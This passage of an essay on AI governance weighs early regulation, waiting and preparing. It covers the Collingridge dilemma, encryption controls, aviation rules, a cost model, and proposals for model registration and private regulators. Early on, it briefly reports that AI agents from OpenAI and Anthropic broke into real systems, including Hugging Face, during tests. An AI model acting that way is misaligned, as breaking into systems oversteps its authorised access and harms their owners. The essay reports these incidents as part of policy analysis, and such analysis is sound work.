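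Narayanan also argued in July that AI does much better at tasks whose results are easy to check. Finding a software flaw is often such a task, because an attack that uses the flaw either works or fails. His account therefore gives little reason to expect AI to improve slowly at hacking.

The incidents of 2026 are a more serious problem for the theory. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models also attacked real systems during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that connecting an agent to a live network is a form of deployment. However, this kind of deployment doesn't require customers or slow changes in how organisations work, so it can happen as soon as a developer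 has a new model.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) recognises that slow adoption offers little protection against attackers. An attacker does not have to retrain staff or reorganise a company, and does not need a very reliable AI agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in only 5 percent of its attempts to break into a computer, and each attempt costs $10. A business would not trust such an agent with its accounts, but a criminal who tries 100 similar targets spends $1,000 and has a better than 99 percent chance of getting into at least one, if each attempt is independent. Biological attacks are different because a failed attempt can use up scarce materials or expose the attacker.

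Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities make it different from earlier technologies and justify exceptional restrictions. They reply that programmers have long had free automated tools that find software flaws far faster than an unaided person can. Those tools became mainly defensive because software makers could use them too, and had better access to their own code than attackers did. This is a good precedent for companies with security teams but a weaker one for schools, hospitals and power grids, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept are at real risk.

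*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but objects that this does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because a sudden change could still follow a gradual start. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out such a change, and admitted in 2025 that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learned to build better versions of themselves. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 study that found AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and Epoch judged in October that AI could not yet automate AI research and development.

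A review in Jotwell, a journal in which lawyers recommend new scholarship, makes the narrower criticism that the argument against drastic measures does not apply to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with much of this, since they support regulating particular uses.

By May 2026 they had also accepted that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. Voluntary tests before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But they expect openly available models to catch up within months, so the delay is useful only if defenders act quickly. They doubt that the federal government is good at the funding and coordination this requires. Governments were slow even when the remedy was cheap and simple. Britain, for example, did not ban the shared factory passwords that Mirai had exploited until 2024,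 eight years after the attacks.

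## Acting early, waiting, or preparing to act

Britain's ban on shared factory passwords came late but was still easy to comply with. Other technologies become far harder to change once people depend on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that control by then "has become costly and slow".

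When there were few cars, for example, a city could have planned its streets and suburbs differently, but nobody knew that exhaust fumes cause smog. By the time a scientist in Los Angeles worked that out in the 1950s, the city already depended on cars. Vermeer sees the same pattern in the Internet. A different domain name system might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments, but hardly anyone was thinking about censorship when engineers designed the system.

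Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A power company that plans ten small plants can stop after the second if something goes wrong, but a company halfway through one large plant has already spent most of its money. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful companies.

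The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often cause familiar harms. A new type of factory may release a pollutant that scientists have studied for decades, and regulators can limit it without understanding the rest of the factory. By that reasoning, AI-assisted bank fraud is easier to regulate than loss of control over an AI system. But the article lists AI among the hard cases because the term covers many different abilities, and a rule aimed at all of them could burden harmless uses and still miss dangerous ones.

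### Early rules that went badly

American controls on encryption are a well-documented failure. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s almost nobody outside government used it. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The NSA feared it would no longer be able to read foreign messages. According to Vermeer, the agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research, and warned an engineers' association that a conference on the subject would break the rules on arms exports.

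For about two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. A company could not export strong encryption unless the authorities could obtain a spare key. For much of the 1990s the usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France used idle computers to find such a key by trial and error in about eight days.

Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The controls also delayed the use of encryption within the United States, just as banks and shops were moving online and needed it. The National Academies concluded in a 1996 report that wider use would do more good than harm, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years.

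Some of the damage outlasted the policy. Engineers had written weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, and it was still causing security flaws in 2015. In 2023 researchers found related weaknesses in a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries.

The policy had worked better at first. In 1979 the NSA began talking openly with universities, and the two sides agreed on a limited review of research. That agreement broke down as businesses found uses for encryption and felt shut out of the decisions. Officials were still enforcing rules designed for a technology that only governments used. They also had trouble controlling something that people could write down and copy, and they would have the same trouble with the parameters of an AI model.

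The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 did less damage, because it soon had little to regulate. Digital tape recorders could make perfect copies of a CD, and record companies feared losing sales. Congress required digital recorders to include a circuit that let people copy an original but not make further copies from the copy. It also added a royalty to the price of recorders and blank tapes. People soon began copying music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover an early portable MP3 player either, because the player took its files from a computer's hard drive. Congress correctly predicted that people would copy digital music but was wrong about which machines they would use.

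Nuclear power is a more contested case. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation arguably made it too expensive, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheap nuclear power would have saved. That estimate depends on a guess about how many more reactors companies would have built under lighter rules. High interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity also hurt the industry from the 1970s.

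*Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the eventual death toll from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed more than three times as many people, about 13,200, in 2010 alone.

However, strict rules may have produced a good safety record, so the record does not show that the rules were too strict. The same article counts nuclear power as a regulatory success, though it accepts that such systems may contain too much precaution. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma.

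### Why aviation rules worked

Aviation is the usual example of strict advance rules that succeeded. Congress passed the first federal air safety law in 1926, at the urging of an industry that thought it could not grow until the public trusted aircraft. The government has licensed pilots and certified aircraft ever since. From February 2009 to January 2025, American airlines had no crash that killed dozens of passengers.

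*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives several reasons for this kind of success. Engineers can build in redundancy, so another system takes over if one fails. Airlines fly many copies of a few standard designs, so a fault in one aircraft can lead to repairs in all of them. Competent organisations run the system and keep careful track of minor failures. Almost everyone also agrees that the risks need strict control, so disputes are mostly about details.

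But people already had experience of flying when regulators wrote these rules. The first federal law came 23 years after the Wright brothers flew, and many later rules followed crashes. Aviation is therefore good evidence that advance rules can work once engineers know what to test for, but weaker support for Anthropic's plan to treat AI models in a similar way.

### A model of the choice

A calculation with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to act early. Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Strict rules cost $20 billion whenever the government adopts them, and they prevent all the harm if adopted now.

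- **Acting now** costs 20, whether or not the technology is dangerous.
- **Waiting** costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is dangerous, the country suffers harm H and then adopts the rules, so the expected cost is 0.1(H + 20).
- **Preparing** means spending 2 now on experts, tests and information. If the technology is dangerous, the government notices sooner and halves the harm, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.1(H/2 + 20).

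| Harm if the technology is dangerous | Act now | Wait | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | **4** | 5 |
| 250 | 20 | 27 | **16.5** |
| 1,000 | **20** | 102 | 54 |

Waiting is cheapest when H is below 40, preparing when it is between 40 and 320, and acting now when it is above 320. These thresholds also depend on the probability of danger. If that probability were 1 percent, preparing would be cheapest even at H = 1,000, costing 7.2 compared with 10.2 for waiting and 20 for acting now. Two people who agree on how bad an AI disaster would be could therefore reasonably want different policies because they disagree about how likely it is.

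Acting early looks better if the government can repeal rules that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose it repeals them soon enough to save half their cost. Acting now then costs 20 if the technology is dangerous and 10 if it is harmless, for an expected cost of 11. At H = 250, that is less than the cost of preparing.

Biologists managed something like this with the experiments they discussed at Asilomar in 1975. They had voluntarily paused some of the work because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. At the meeting, about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers and journalists, agreed to resume it with specific restrictions. Vermeer reports that researchers everywhere observed the pause and that it is widely considered a success. It helped that the researchers were a small community and relied heavily on public funding. A similar understanding about editing the DNA of human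 embryos failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Laws can also be much harder to end than a voluntary pause, as the encryption controls showed.

Irreversible harm is another reason to act early. Suppose a company publishes a dangerous AI model, and the copies cause 250 of harm a year for five years, whatever rules the government adopts afterwards. H is then 1,250. Acting now still costs 20, while waiting costs 127 and preparing costs 66.5, even if preparation halves the harm every year. Preparation may not help at all if the harm comes all at once, before anyone can respond. Preparing would then cost 29 at H = 250, slightly more than waiting.

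The model assumes that early rules work, which favors acting early. If lawmakers understood the technology so poorly that their rules prevented only 60 percent of the harm, acting now would cost 60 at H = 1,000, and preparing would again cost less, at 54. The Audio Home Recording Act is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock recommend preparing to act, a strategy they call "radical optionality" because it would give governments as many good options as possible. They would spend an almost unlimited amount of public money on it. They assume that AI might change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. They also assume that nobody can yet say what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it, and that building the necessary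 institutions takes years.

In their view, leaving AI to the market therefore only postpones government involvement. An unprepared government would regulate in a hurry and could damage the industry without protecting the public.

They also reject the precautionary principle in its strictest form. Every important technology carries some risk, so demanding proof of safety first would rule out very advanced AI for the foreseeable future, and it would ignore the harm a ban can do. They object less to the European Union's version, which compares the costs of regulating with the costs of not regulating. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also discussed the danger that Europe will adopt rules without the expertise to enforce them.

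Some scholars defend the principle only for catastrophes. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefit could be infinite too. They add that authoritarian countries would probably continue the research if democracies stopped. Their reply counters the argument from infinite loss, but someone who thinks AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one can still favour strict rules.

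Many of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give the government more information. Developers of frontier AI would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a federal agency in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one e-mail every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock also propose adding audits later to check that companies follow their own policies.

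The law could also protect employees from punishment for reporting serious dangers, even if their company has done nothing illegal. American railway workers already have this protection. California's SB 53 gives similar protection only to AI employees whose jobs involve dealing with catastrophic risks.

Other proposals would make the government more competent. Congress would write CAISI into law and increase its budget, which is about a tenth of what Britain gives its AI Security Institute. Agencies would hire experts faster and could call on a reserve of specialists from private companies in an emergency. The government would publish voluntary security standards to help developers protect their models from foreign spies, and could require federal contractors to meet them.

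Winter and Bullock want any binding rules to be easy to update. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek's far cheaper training made that threshold outdated. Under the bill, the legislature would have had to pass another law to change it, whereas a regulator could have done so much sooner.

They also advise Congress not to override state AI laws until it has decided on a federal policy. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a federal replacement could take years. The failed moratorium of 2025 would have overridden nearly all state AI regulation before Congress had decided how to regulate AI. According to Winter and Bullock, Congress had never done this with a new technology.

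They justify nearly unlimited spending by pointing to how much is at stake, but in the model very high stakes are a reason to act now. Their position makes more sense if early rules would also be very expensive. Suppose the rules cost 200 because they would delay new medicines and other large benefits. At H = 1,000, acting now would then cost 200, waiting 120 and preparing 72.

### Objections from both sides

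Supporters of light regulation worry that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. The model leaves this risk out. Suppose a government that has prepared has a 20 percent chance of adopting the rules even if the technology is harmless. That adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.6 to the cost of preparing. At H = 250, the total would be 20.1, slightly more than for acting now but still less than the 27 for waiting.

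Bullock (2026) admits he cannot promise this won't happen. He and Winter count on elected politicians to restrain the agencies, but this offers little protection if the politicians are the ones abusing their power. As a recent example, they cite the Department of War, which they think misused powers meant for emergencies and foreign enemies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. For this reason they do not propose broader emergency powers, although many people who worry about AI catastrophes have wanted them.

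Denying the government new powers might not prevent abuse, because officials can misuse the powers they already have. The White House restricted Mythos and Fable with export controls, which existed long before either model. Most of the proposed measures, such as hiring experts and protecting whistleblowers, would give officials little direct power over companies, so these measures are easier to defend than a general promise to use new powers sparingly.

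People who fear a catastrophe have the opposite objection, that preparing could amount to much the same thing as waiting. Winter and Bullock want the government to regulate once the need is clear, but people will disagree about when that is. Conditional rules, which the two support, would partly solve this. For example, lawmakers could decide in advance that a developer must delay a release if its model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The rule would still require a reliable test for that ability. It would also require someone with the authority to enforce the delay, because a well-informed agency without that authority might foresee a disaster and be unable to stop it.

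Bullock accepts that people confident in strict rules can reasonably think his plan is too weak, but argues that they should still prefer it to current policy. That seems right unless politicians use preparation as an excuse to put off rules. Even the preparation has been modest. CAISI still has a small staff, and voluntary access to models is little use without enough experts to examine them.

### Registration and private regulators

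A register of AI models would give the government information and some power to act on it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models before selling them in a country. Developers would not have to pass any test, but they would tell the government in confidence how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it, and what they know about its abilities and risks.

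Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers have to check that a new worker is allowed to work. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and lawful businesses would have to stop buying the service. This would also work for foreign developers that want American customers, but it would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded an open-weight model. Supporters of light regulation might also object that the power to suspend a registration is close to the power to refuse a licence.

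They have more reason to like Hadfield's proposal to register AI agents. Suppose someone tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online, which the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman once suggested as a test of AI. If the agent orders stock from a factory and never pays, the factory cannot sue until it finds out who is responsible for the agent. American companies already have to name someone who will accept legal papers for them, and a register could similarly link each agent to a responsible person or company. Victims could then trace harm more easily, which would make lawsuits more useful without requiring anyone to approve the agent's work in advance.

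*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) also proposes creating a competitive industry of private regulators. A government would decide what results it wants and license several firms to achieve them, and every AI developer would have to hire one. The firms would compete on cost and efficiency, and any that failed to deliver the results could lose their licence. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these firms would regulate.

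Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government might require high confidence that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. Private regulators would test this by trying to get past the model's safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. A group of government experts would decide which regulators' methods were good enough.

The plan is meant to solve two problems. Governments struggle to write detailed technical rules for AI because it changes so fast, but if they leave the details to AI companies, the companies also decide how much risk everyone else must accept. Under the plan, the government would decide how much risk is acceptable, and private firms would have a commercial reason to invent better tests. Winter and Bullock like the general idea but stress that private bodies cannot do the job alone, since only a government can force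 an unwilling company to comply.

A competitive market for private regulation also needs enough customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support several regulators, and only a few companies build frontier models. Private regulators would also have reason to go easy on the companies that pay them. Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies as a warning. The agencies did badly before the 2008 financial crisis, when they had no formal government oversight and the law shielded them from liability for mistakes. Another warning they cite is the FAA's supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, and they call that supervision grossly underfunded.

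The plan to license private regulators would work best where a government can count the results. For self-driving cars, the government could compare accident rates and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often. But it cannot rank regulators by how many biological attacks they have prevented, so its own experts would have to judge the quality of the regulators' tests. Governments would therefore still have to hire experts for the most dangerous uses of AI, even with private regulators.
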